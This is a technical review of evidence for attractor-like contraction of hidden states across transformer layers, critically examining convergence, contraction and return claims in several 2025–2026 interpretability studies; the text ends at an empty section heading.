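# Evidence for attractor-like contraction of hidden states in late transformer layers

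## Hidden states, depth and what would count as an attractor

A transformer language model predicts text by passing vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Several research groups have measured these vectors layer by layer and reported that they move closer together. In some studies, the vectors for prompts with related meanings end up in a shared region. In others, a vector that the experimenter has perturbed moves back toward its original path. Researchers often call this behaviour "attractor-like", a term from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of applying a rule to a state repeatedly. That theory defines an attractor by exact conditions that an ordinary transformer does not satisfy, so the reports have to be restated as claims that measurements on a finite stack of layers could confirm or refute.

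### From tokens to scores

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Every layer then changes these vectors. The hidden state h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, with h(0) the embedding. GPT-2 Small, an old but well-studied model, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

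A layer does not replace the state it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

The residual stream is the running vector that collects these additions. Each update f_l combines attention, which brings in information from earlier token positions, with a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Because every step is an addition, the last state is the sum of the embedding, all the attention outputs and all the feed-forward outputs. *DySem* (2026), a paper on measuring sentence similarity, gives this expanded form.

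The formula omits the states at other positions, which attention also uses, so f_l is a function of h(l) alone only while those states stay fixed. They do stay fixed when an experimenter changes the state at the last position of a prompt, because earlier positions never attend to later ones.

After the last layer L, the model normalises the state to a standard scale and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that produces one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) writes the logits as W_U · LN(h(L)), where LN is the normalisation and W_U is the unembedding. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

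### Layer number as time

The sequence h(0), h(1), …, h(L) at one position is its depth trajectory. One can treat it as a dynamical system in which the layer number is time. Farid points out that the residual update has the form of one step of Euler's method, the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation. In this view, the tokens are particles, their hidden states are positions, and attention is the force between them.

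Studies differ in which hidden states they follow through the layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, followed only the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, recording its state before every attention step and every feed-forward step, which gives 64 time steps for 32 layers. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, mostly averaged the states over all token positions and followed that average from layer to layer. A result about one of these trajectories may not hold for the other.

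Each step of text generation produces one token and includes a full pass through the layers. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. Repetition loops, in which a model writes the same phrase over and over, develop across these token steps. Farid had GPT-2 Small and another small open model, Pythia-160M, continue 40 prompts while always taking the highest-scoring token. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. The GPT-2 loops were 4 to 53 tokens long. As they repeated, the smallest gap between the score of the loop's next token and that of its closest rival grew from a median of 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth.

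Such a loop is a fairly good attractor, because the same weights act at every step and the run can continue indefinitely. However, the text keeps growing and never returns to an earlier state, so only the recent tokens recur. The loop is also not evidence about late layers, although the word "attractor" is used for both. Each token in the loop passes only once through 12 different layers, and those layers could increase the differences between states at every step.

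### Contraction, fixed points and basins

Let F be a map that takes states to states. F is a contraction if there is a constant k below one such that, for every pair of states x and y,

distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · distance(x, y)

A fixed point of F is a state p that F leaves unchanged, so F(p) = p. *Attract Repel*, a set of university notes on maps of the number line, defines a fixed point p as attracting a starting point x when the sequence F(x), F(F(x)) and so on tends to p. The basin of p is the set of all starting points it attracts, and p is an attractor when its basin includes every point within some positive distance of p.

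An attractor can also be a larger set. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), lecture notes on iterated maps, defines a closed set A as attracting x if the images of x eventually enter any neighbourhood of A and stay there. To count as an attracting set, A must also map exactly onto itself. Milnor proposed a looser definition, in which a randomly chosen starting point needs only a positive probability of ending up at A, and no essentially smaller set attracts the same starting points. All these definitions assume that the same map acts at every step and that the number of steps is unlimited.

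Banach's fixed-point theorem, from 1922, links contraction to attraction. If a contraction F maps a complete space (one with no missing limit points, such as ordinary vectors with ordinary distance) into itself, then F has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. Each step reduces the remaining distance to at most k times its previous value.

The map x → 0.5x + 1, or x + (1 − 0.5x) in residual form, is a simple example of a contraction. Starting at 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on. Starting at −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5 and so on. Both sequences approach 2, and the distance between them halves at every step, from 16 to 8 to 4 to 2. The fixed point 2 is therefore an attractor, and its basin is the entire number line. The theorem's guarantee of a single fixed point matters for language models because, if a contraction could run for long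 enough, it would bring every prompt to the same state.

States can get closer together without there being an attractor. Under the map x → x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upward, any two different starting points move closer together at every step, but no single contraction factor k below one holds for all pairs, and the map has no fixed point. Both states grow without bound, ever more slowly. This map is much like a residual stream in which the states keep growing.

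### Why depth does not meet the theorem's terms

Every layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so there is no single F. Layer 21 will generally change a state that layer 20 leaves unchanged. For example, suppose odd layers apply x → 0.5x + 1, with fixed point 2, and even layers apply x → 0.5x + 3, with fixed point 6. The distance between two states still halves at each layer, but both states end up alternating between about 3.33 and 4.67 instead of approaching 2 or 6. If every layer had a different map, the point they approach would keep changing. States can therefore contract toward each other across layers without having a common fixed point.

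Mathematicians have a notion of attraction for rules that change with time, called the pullback attractor. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) describes it as a family of sets, one for each moment, defined by moving the starting time further and further into the past. This definition doesn't help with transformers either, because a transformer has no hidden states before its embedding.

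Transformers also have few layers over which states can converge. Farid gives the range as 6 to about 100 and concludes that attractors and similar concepts need finite-time replacements when layers are treated as time steps. How far states converge in so few steps depends heavily on k. Twelve steps leave about 0.02% of the original distance at k = 0.5, which is convergence for most purposes, but 54% at k = 0.95. Both maps are contractions with the same kind of attractor in the limit, but in the second case a twelve-layer model would stop less than halfway to it.

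The residual form adds a difficulty of its own. If two states differ by δ before a layer, then after it they differ by

δ + f_l(h + δ) − f_l(h)

An update that does not react to δ passes the difference on unchanged. For the difference to shrink, the layer has to respond to it with something that points, at least partly, the opposite way. So contraction is not what a residual stream does by default, and a layer that makes a large update may contract nothing. (A difference that merely persists can still come to look small if the states around it undergo norm growth, that is, lengthen from layer to layer.)

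What remains usable is a rate over a fixed number of layers. The perturbation gain of a layer is the size of a displacement after it divided by the size before. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent averages the logarithm of this factor over n layers, for very small displacements. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, work with its largest value over all directions:

λ = (1/n) · log σ₁

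Here σ₁ is the greatest factor by which the n layers together stretch any tiny displacement. If λ is negative, every direction shrinks over the n layers as a whole, and if it is positive, at least one direction grows, while the others may grow, shrink or stay the same. Both numbers can be defined without a fixed point or an infinite run. Unlike a standard transformer, a looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly, so the classical definitions can apply to it literally.

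### Measuring distance

Two measures for comparing hidden states recur in this literature. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity measures only direction. It is the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 because they point in the same direction, but their Euclidean distance is 5.

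For groups of prompts, the within-to-between ratio divides the mean distance between states in one group by their mean distance to states outside it. A ratio near one means that states are, on average, about as far from each other as from states outside the group, and a ratio near zero means that the groups form tight, well-separated clusters. Pandey and colleagues use a similar measure, the convergence index, which subtracts the mean distance within the group from the mean distance to the rest. Both measures depend on the choice of distance, which matters because hidden states tend to grow longer with depth and to share a common direction (anisotropy).

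### Three claims

The reports of attractor-like behaviour bear on three different claims.

The convergence claim (claim 1) is that states with a common meaning or a common output come together in later layers. Pandey and colleagues use "attractor-like" in this sense for prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions, and they describe their findings as observational. The claim would be supported if the ratio of within-group to between-group distances fell with depth in a trained model, and fell further than in a null baseline (the same measurement on shuffled labels or on an untrained network). A flat ratio would count against the claim, and so would one that fell just as far in the untrained network. Shrinking within-group distances alone would not be enough, because unrelated prompts might be converging at the same rate.

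The contraction claim (claim 2) is that the layers themselves bring nearby states closer together with depth, whether or not those states have anything in common. It predicts perturbation gains below one and a negative largest exponent. It is the easiest of the three claims to refute, because one direction that reliably stretches is enough. Weaker versions, in which most directions shrink or the shrinking happens only in some layers or around some states, are reasonable, but they don't guarantee that two arbitrary neighbours will approach each other.

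The return claim (claim 3) is that if an experimenter displaces a state partway through the stack, the remaining layers bring it back to the path it would have followed. Fernando and Guitchounts tested something like this by moving the state of Llama 3.1 8B to chosen points and watching where it went. The natural measure is the gap between the displaced and undisplaced runs of the same prompt at the same later layer. A gap that closes supports the claim, while one that persists or widens refutes it for that displacement. A state that drifts towards the average of all prompts has not returned, because the target is the prompt's own path. The result has to include the size of the displacement, because a system can recover from small displacements and not from large ones.

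If the layers contract a whole region that contains both the original path and the displaced state, some degree of return follows. Convergence does not follow, at least in the relative sense that the ratio measures, because shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. Conversely, neither tight clusters of related prompts nor recovery from the few displacements tested shows that the layers contract arbitrary small differences.

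### Two small maps compared

A numerical example illustrates the independence of claims 1 and 2. Suppose one group of states sits at 8 and 10 on the number line, another sits at −6 and −4, and each step applies x → 0.5x + 1. Every distance halves at every step, so the contraction claim holds. The return claim also holds, since a state pushed 3 units off its path is 1.5 units off after one step and 0.75 after two. But the groups become no more distinct, because the distance between them shrinks by the same factor as the distances within them.

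The map x → x + 0.5x(1 − x²), on the interval from −1 to 1, behaves more like a classifier. It has attractors at 1 and −1, and 0 is the boundary between their basins. Suppose one group starts at 0.6 and 0.8 and the other at −0.6 and −0.8.

| Step | Within / between, x → 0.5x + 1 | Ratio | Within / between, classifier-like map | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 14 | 0.143 | 0.200 / 1.40 | 0.143 |
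| 1 | 1 / 7 | 0.143 | 0.152 / 1.74 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 0.5 / 3.5 | 0.143 | 0.056 / 1.93 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.25 / 1.75 | 0.143 | 0.005 / 1.99 | 0.003 |

The classifier-like map clearly satisfies the convergence claim but violates the contraction claim near the boundary. States at −0.05 and 0.05 begin 0.1 apart, are 0.34 apart after three steps and almost 2 apart after ten, an average logarithmic growth rate of about 0.3 per step. States in the same group can also move apart at first. For example, 0.05 and 0.15 both end at 1, but the distance between them more than doubles over the first two steps before it shrinks. Whether a state returns after being pushed away depends on the push. A state moved from 0.94 to 0.5 heads back towards 1, but one moved from 0.94 to −0.1 ends at −1.

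Real classifiers can behave this way. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, trained small fully connected networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. In narrow, deep networks they found ridges of large positive exponents along the class boundary, separating what they call basins of attraction, one for each class. On handwritten digits the exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the ten clusters and clearly larger at the edges. The paper notes that the weights change from layer to layer, so "basin" is a loose term here. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) reports that ridges and class boundaries similarly coincide in networks with continuous depth, and that the later part of the dynamics mainly accentuates the separation between classes.

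However, stretching does not always peak at the boundary. In the networks that Storm and colleagues studied, the ridges faded as the layers became wider. Panahi and colleagues prove, for two idealised classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, that the stretching from input to output probability peaks exactly at the boundary. At the logit, one step before the probability, the result depends on the training loss. Squared error gives a peak at the boundary, whereas cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, gives the same stretching everywhere. A peak at the last hidden state requires further conditions. We therefore cannot infer where, or whether, a model's hidden states contract from its ability to sort prompts into classes.

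## Distances between prompts measured layer by layer

The most direct way to look for convergence is to run a set of prompts through a model and calculate how far apart their hidden states are after each layer. This doesn't alter the states, so the results are observational. They bear mainly on the convergence claim, that states with a common meaning or output come together in later layers. The results depend heavily on whether a study uses last-token or averaged states, and on how it combines within-group and between-group distances into one number.

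### Words about the same topic

Pandey and colleagues took 30 prompts, ten each about animals, vehicles and emotions. The examples they give are single words such as "cat", "ferry" and "grief". They ran the prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers), and scaled every vector to length one so that norm growth could not affect the distances.

Their convergence index, the between-group distance minus the within-group distance, stayed near zero in the early layers and rose from about the middle of each network. It peaked at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen, compared with only 0.02 to 0.03 when the category labels were shuffled. The peaks came at layers 9–10 of 12, 17–19 of 22 and 23–24 of 28, depending on the category, so the rise the authors call monotonic must stop before the last layer.

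The index can rise without any category contracting. Two unit vectors are 1.00 apart when their cosine similarity is 0.5 and 1.41 apart when they are perpendicular. If every pair of prompts, related or not, starts at a cosine of 0.5, the index is zero. If the categories then become perpendicular to each other while the distances within each category stay the same, the index rises to 0.41, the same as GPT-2's peak. The categories could also have spread out, provided that they moved apart faster than they spread. Distinguishing these cases requires separate values for the distances within and between categories, but the paper reports only their difference.

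Shuffling the category labels shows that the categories matter, but not whether the groups contract or merely separate. A shuffled "category" mixes animals, vehicles and emotions, so the mean distances within and between such categories are nearly equal at every layer in either case. In another control, permuting the order of the layers removed the rise, as it would remove any trend with depth.

An untrained network would be a better baseline because it would show how much of the rise comes from the architecture alone. Pandey and colleagues ran one and reported how the curvature of the trajectories and the similarity between adjacent layers changed, but they give no value for the convergence index. Their abstract nonetheless lists convergence among the effects that vanish in the untrained network.

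The paper also doesn't explain why the caption to a different figure, about ambiguous words such as "bank", gives a 6.5-fold separation "in mock data". The endpoints in that caption (0.103 and 0.666) are almost the same as those the text reports for GPT-2 (0.11 and 0.67). Nothing connects the convergence index itself with mock data, but until the authors explain the caption, their numbers deserve less weight than the small p-values suggest.

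### Clusters explained as an iterated function system

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it 28 prompts about four fictional worlds, seven for each, and found four clear clusters at layer 24. A question about Gandalf and one about Mount Doom ended up close together despite having few words in common. Arithmetic tasks formed clusters at layer 16, works of literature at 18, programming languages at 19 and natural languages at 27. The model has 32 layers, so some of these clusters appear late and others only around halfway through.

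To explain the clusters, Chytas and Singh turn to iterated function systems. Such a system is a finite set of contractions, f₁ to f_N, that act together. Each step replaces a set of points S with the union of its images:

F(S) = f₁(S) ∪ f₂(S) ∪ … ∪ f_N(S)

Repeating this step from any closed and bounded starting set converges to the same limiting set, the system's attractor. With the two maps x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 on the number line, the attractor is the Cantor set, a fractal set of points between 0 and 1. With a single map, it is one fixed point, as in Banach's theorem. Chytas and Singh conjecture that the layers leading up to a cluster act as such a contractive process, with one attractor for each concept. The conjecture is appealing partly because the clusters are nested. At layer 16, arithmetic prompts group by number of digits, then by addition or subtraction, then by the particular number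 added or subtracted, which looks somewhat like a fractal.

The theory fits awkwardly, however, because an iterated function system has only one attractor. If each concept has its own attractor, each needs its own system, and something in the prompt has to select the right one, even though the layers are the same for every prompt.

The main empirical claim behind the account is that prompts about one concept are much closer together at the clustering layer than at layer 0. Whether this can be true depends on which state represents the prompt. In Llama, the state at layer 0 is the token's embedding, so two questions that end in a question mark have identical last-token states there. The distance between them starts at zero and can't shrink. For such prompts, the claim makes sense only if each prompt's vector is an average over its tokens.

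Chytas and Singh also pick the layer after looking at the distances. For every layer, they calculate the mean distance between the concepts' centres, subtract the mean distance of the states from their own concept's centre, and choose the layer where the result is largest. Some layer always has the highest score, even with random labels, and the score is ambiguous in the same way as the convergence index because it rises when the centres move apart. The procedure is sensible for choosing where to intervene in a model, but it is less suitable for showing that the layers contract, since it selects the most favourable layer and ignores the later ones.

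The fitted map has a more basic problem. For each concept, Chytas and Singh look for a matrix M, a vector t and a number of repetitions such that applying

φ(V) = MV + t

repeatedly to the layer-0 states gives approximately the states at the clustering layer. They require the operator norm of M, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, to be below one. The fitted map is therefore a contraction regardless of what the model does. In the extreme case, M could be zero and t the centre of the cluster. This map sends every prompt to the centre in one step, and the remaining error is just the spread of the cluster. Any tight cluster will thus have a contraction that fits it well, however the cluster arose. Fitting M without the constraint, and checking its norm on prompts held out from the fit, would have been a real test.

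Subtracting the average state of toxic comments at layer 16 reduced Llama 2 7B's toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, compared with 49.9 for a light form of fine-tuning. But this only requires the average state to carry information about the concept. Adding or subtracting such a vector could work equally well in a model whose layers don't contract hidden states.

### Paraphrases of one document

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) reports within-group and between-group distances separately, so readers can see what changed. The test document, 609 words long and mostly in Russian, described an AI agent's identity, priorities and memory. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases by hand and compared them with seven documents of similar length and format about other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. The vectors were averages over all tokens, and the distance was one minus the cosine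 similarity. The ratios in the table follow from the published means.

| Model and layer | Within the paraphrase group | Between groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 0.39 |
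| Gemma 2 9B, layer 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.36 |

In Llama, the average distance between the paraphrases fell by 34% from layer 8 to layer 24. The distance from the paraphrases to documents about different agents also fell, by 15%. The ratio of the first distance to the second therefore fell by 22%, from 0.41 to 0.32. So some of the convergence is specific to the shared meaning, but the 34% figure alone overstates how much.

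The change across these layers is also uneven. From layer 8 to layer 16 the paraphrases moved apart, and the ratio fell only because the other documents moved away faster. Subtracting one distance from the other, as Pandey and colleagues did, would have given Vasilenko 0.0154, 0.0208 and 0.0151. This difference is largest at layer 16, where the paraphrases are farthest apart, and ends slightly below where it started.

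Vasilenko presents Gemma 2 9B as a replication, but its results differ. Between layers 8 and 24, the distance within the group falls at each measured layer, by 23% in all, while the distance between groups falls by 30%. The ratio of within-group to between-group distance therefore rises from 0.33 to 0.36, so by the standard of relative convergence, the paraphrases became slightly less distinct.

Vasilenko's significance tests ask whether the two groups differ at a given layer. They clearly do, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of the documents produced a difference as large as the observed one. The p-values from the t-tests, as small as 10⁻³⁶, mean little because the tests treat 28 pairs drawn from only eight documents as independent. Paraphrases of a shorter prompt about a financial analyst also clustered, and Vasilenko accepts that such clustering is a general property of language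 models. Vasilenko explicitly makes a geometric claim about where the documents lie and leaves open whether the layers pull them there.

When Vasilenko replaced the averages with last-token states, the effect disappeared. At layer 8 of Llama, the mean distance was 0.234 within the group and 0.238 between groups, and layers 16 and 24 looked similar. The cluster is not visible in the state from which the model predicts the next token. Averaging well over a thousand token states cancels much of what differs between two documents, and paraphrases already share many of their content words. Averages of the raw embeddings might also cluster to some extent, but the experiment starts at layer 8 and has no untrained baseline. It also stops at layer 24 of 32 in Llama, so it does not cover the last quarter of the model.

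*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives better evidence that shared meaning brings hidden states together. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones. Randomly paired sentences had zero similarity at every layer, so it is unlikely that all sentences were simply drawing together. However, the similarity between paraphrases rises between the early and central layers, so this result supports the convergence claim but not specifically for the late layers.

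Even states that share a meaning are far from forming a single point. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) examined such states in four models and found that the unprocessed geometry groups texts by language. The states for one meaning occupy a region that is wider in some directions than others, with a small core common to all versions and a large spread between versions.

### Contraction towards a reference state

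None of these studies measures how one layer changes a distance. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, at least define such a measure. Their subject is hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or has no basis in the context. They propose that hallucinating states fall towards a reference state μ(l), the average state after layer l over prompts with almost no content, such as single tokens. If F_l is the whole layer, including the residual addition, then the layer is radially contractive on a region when there is a factor α below one such that, for every state h in the region,

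‖F_l(h) − μ(l+1)‖ ≤ α · ‖h − μ(l)‖

This condition is weaker than contraction in Banach's sense because it only concerns each state's distance from a centre that moves from layer to layer. Two neighbouring states can both approach the centre and still move apart sideways.

If a state enters the region and all the following layers are radially contractive, its distance from the reference shrinks by at least the factor α each time. Cherukuri and Varshney prove this "trapping" theorem, but it is little more than repeated multiplication, and the interesting part is whether real layers meet the condition. A second theorem tries to derive the condition from nearly uniform attention and from a normalisation step that shrinks differences. It arrives at

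α = L_LN · (1 + L_A + L_F)

where L_LN is the factor for the normalisation, and L_A and L_F bound how strongly the attention and feed-forward outputs react to a change in the state. A value of L_LN below one is not enough to bring α below one. With L_LN = 0.9 and L_A = L_F = 0.1, for example, α is 1.08. The theorem also places the normalisation after the residual sum. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments instead normalise the input to each attention and feed-forward step and leave the running sum as it is, so this source of contraction is missing from their residual streams.

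Cherukuri and Varshney mostly measured how well factual and hallucinated examples separate. On a set of short factual questions (HaluEval QA), the factual states in Llama 3.2 1B had 4.55 times the variance of the hallucinated ones. On a set of multi-step questions (MuSiQue), the ratio was 10. For summaries it was 1.45, and in Gemma 2 2B it was 1.01. The hallucinated states are evidently more tightly clustered in some tasks, but comparing the two variances at one layer does not show whether earlier layers reduced either of them.

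In Llama 3.2 1B, hallucinated and factual examples separate best at layer 1 on the multi-step questions, with an AUROC of 1.000, and at layer 3 on the short factual ones, with 0.983. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated example above a random factual one, so 0.5 is chance. Such early separation counts against a gradual collapse, because so few layers leave little room for a slow fall into a basin. The prompt templates for these tasks include the answers, and differences in their wording are a more likely cause.

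The paper could easily have tested contraction directly, because it defines a local contraction ratio, the distance to the reference after a layer divided by the distance before it, and uses it in a controller that steers the model away from hallucinations. But it tabulates no layer-by-layer values. It does plot how often states enter and leave a basin, for one model and one dataset at a single layer, and presents this as verification of the trapping theorem. Rates from one layer can't establish what happens across successive layers.

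### Distances that grow with depth

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts have zero probability of producing exactly the same last-token state if the initial weights are random and training lasts a finite number of steps. This theorem doesn't exclude contraction, since a map such as x → 0.5x + 1 brings points closer together without ever merging them. But it implies that "collapse" can only be approximate in a trained model.

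The experiments that accompany the proof are more informative here. The authors collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, compared all pairs (about 5 billion) and recorded the smallest Euclidean distance between last-token states. In GPT-2 and Gemma 3 models this minimum typically grew with depth. For other models they give three layers:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
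|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Even if the closest pair changes from layer to layer, the two Llama 3.1 8B prompts that were 0.001 apart after the first layer must be at least 0.620 apart after the last, because no pair is closer than that at the last layer. Their distance therefore grew roughly 600-fold or more.

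Prompts with almost identical states after one layer probably end in the same token, and their states differ little because attention has not yet brought in much of the context. Later layers add information from different earlier tokens, so the 600-fold increase in distance does not show that the layers stretch small differences by that factor. The distances also include any norm growth. The contraction claim is about how a layer changes a small difference while the states at all other positions stay fixed.

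Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, measured how a set of prompts spreads out across layers. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and followed the last token of each chunk through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. The singular values, which measure the extent of the set along its main directions, grow with depth, and they write that the clusters "stretch more and more after each layer". Plotted together, the trajectories can look at first as if they converge, because they form a bundle around a common path, but the bundle is tight only relative to the distance it travels.

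They also tried to predict each later state from an earlier one by rotating and stretching the whole set of states. The variance of the prediction error grew as exp(λ · layer), with λ about 0.18 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.27 in Llama 2 7B, so the typical error grew by about 9% and 14% per layer, respectively. This error measures how far individual trajectories depart from the common motion, not the distance between prompts. Still, neither the error nor the singular values suggest that unrelated prompts approach each other in absolute terms.

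In their baselines, sequences of random tokens also form a bundle, on a path close to that of real text, so the bundle has little to do with meaning. In a GPT-2 with reset weights, the trajectories run straight and nearly parallel, and neighbours remain neighbours. When only layers 13 to 24 are reset, the states stop travelling and drift around the positions they reached at layer 12. The stretching therefore comes from training. The pattern may not hold at the last layer of newer models, because the predictions fail there in Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models.

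Distances between the tokens of a single text follow yet another pattern. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) measured them in GPT-2 on sequences of 100 tokens. The mean distance rose in the early layers and then levelled off or declined. The mean length of the token vectors did the same, so the late decline may reflect shorter vectors rather than more similar tokens.

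### Neighbours that end in the same word

Comparing nearest neighbours avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying every vector by the same number does not change which vectors are closest to each other. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, used this method to check an assumption behind their study of dimensionality. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, with each passage cut off at a noun. Some sets had only a few different final nouns, while others had thousands. For each passage, they took the hidden state at the final noun in Qwen3-8B and calculated the fraction of its nearest neighbours that came from passages ending in the same noun. They set the number of neighbours equal to the number of other passages ending in that noun, so a perfect cluster would score 1.

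In the early and middle layers, the score was close to 1 for every set. It fell in the later layers, most of all for the sets with many different nouns, where it reached about 0.2 to 0.4 in the final layers. If nouns had no effect on the arrangement, the expected score would be one divided by the number of nouns, which for the most varied sets is about a thousand times lower than the measured score. Passages that end in the same noun are therefore still much closer together in the final layers than chance would predict, but they are grouped much less tightly than in earlier layers.

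Late layers mix a noun's states with those of other nouns, even though the noun usually keeps much of its meaning from one passage to the next. This fits poorly with a broad version of the convergence claim, but it is consistent with a narrower version in which late layers arrange states by the token they predict next. If they do, passages that end in the same word but continue differently should separate.

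### Which results really conflict

Most of the growing distances are compatible with relative convergence. If the mean distance within a group grows from 1 to 10 while the distance to other groups grows from 2 to 40, both distances increase, but the within-to-between ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25. So the minimum distances that Nikolaou and colleagues recorded and the stretching that Sarfati and colleagues found contradict the idea that prompts in general approach each other as raw vectors, but not the idea that related prompts form clusters.

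The difference between Llama and Gemma in Vasilenko's data is harder to dismiss. The ratio fell in one model and rose in the other, even though the documents, layer numbers and distance measure were the same. Layer 24 is not equally deep in both models, because Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. Measuring at every layer might reveal a common trend, but the existing data don't show one.

The studies conflict most clearly on ambiguous words. Pandey and colleagues report that sentences using a word such as "bank" in two senses move steadily apart from about layer 5 of GPT-2 Small to its last layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) tested the same model, along with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, and found that the states of a word in different contexts were farthest apart in the middle layers and partly converged again in the final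 ones. One study used Euclidean distance on normalised vectors and the other used cosine distance, but this can't explain the conflict. For unit vectors, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the two rise and fall together. The results may differ because Pandey and colleagues averaged over whole sentences. Their result on ambiguous words is also the one whose figure caption mentions mock data.

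In the same experiment, the unembedding was applied to the intermediate states at each layer to get next-token predictions. The predictions for the two contexts kept diverging and differed most in the late layers, even as the states themselves moved closer in angle. Convergence in angle therefore doesn't imply that the outputs are converging. A component common to all the states could produce this pattern if it grew in the last layers, because it would reduce every cosine distance while preserving the differences that matter for prediction.

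## How vector length and shared directions distort measured distances

The measured distance between two hidden states depends on their lengths and any direction they share, as well as on how similar their prompts are. As the vectors grow longer, the Euclidean distances between them increase even if the angles stay the same. Anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in a common direction, raises cosine similarities without any change in the differences between the states. The same set of states can therefore seem to converge or diverge, depending on the measure.

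### Why hidden states get longer

Most current language models are "pre-norm": like Llama and Qwen, they normalise the input to each step but not the residual stream itself, so nothing resets its length before the final normalisation. If a step adds an update u to a state h, the new squared length is

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·u + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so even an update perpendicular to h makes the state longer. The state gets shorter only if u points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that successive updates are unlikely to do this consistently in a high-dimensional space.

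If all updates have the same size, the hidden state's length grows with the square root of the number of updates when they are perpendicular to the state, and in direct proportion to that number when they point along it. Exponential growth requires updates that get larger with depth. Each step receives a normalised input, so a longer state does not automatically produce a larger update. To produce larger updates, later layers need larger weights or a stronger response to what the state contains.

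The first detailed measurements suggested that hidden states grow exponentially in length from layer to layer. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that states in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. In the attention layers, the weights grew at about the same rate as the outputs. Their favoured explanation, which they offered as a guess, was that a model can't easily delete old information from the stream, because each layer receives only a normalised copy, which doesn't show how large a vector it would have to subtract. It is easier to write new information 4.5% larger, which makes the old information relatively smaller. But in some EleutherAI models the length fell instead, and a commenter on the post pointed out that it always fell in the last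 two layers. In those layers, Euclidean distances could shrink just because the vectors get shorter.

Later work confirms the growth but does not find a single law for it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M the first and last layers change the length a lot and the middle layers change it little. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the final states of a pre-norm transformer trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) grow at most exponentially with the number of layers. This upper limit is also compatible with slow growth.

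Architecture largely determines how long the states get. Post-norm models normalise the stream after each addition, which keeps its scale under control at every depth (*SiameseNorm*, 2026). In experiments by Figliolia and Millidge, standard models reached lengths up to 120 times those of a variant that stores length and direction separately. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) varied the scaling of each layer's input and output with depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, their pre-norm model ended with 4 times the variance of an ordinary one, which corresponds to states about twice as long, and it had a lower loss. Raw distances from different models, such as 20 in one and 10 in another, therefore can't be compared without knowing the lengths of the states.

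### Two measures, opposite conclusions

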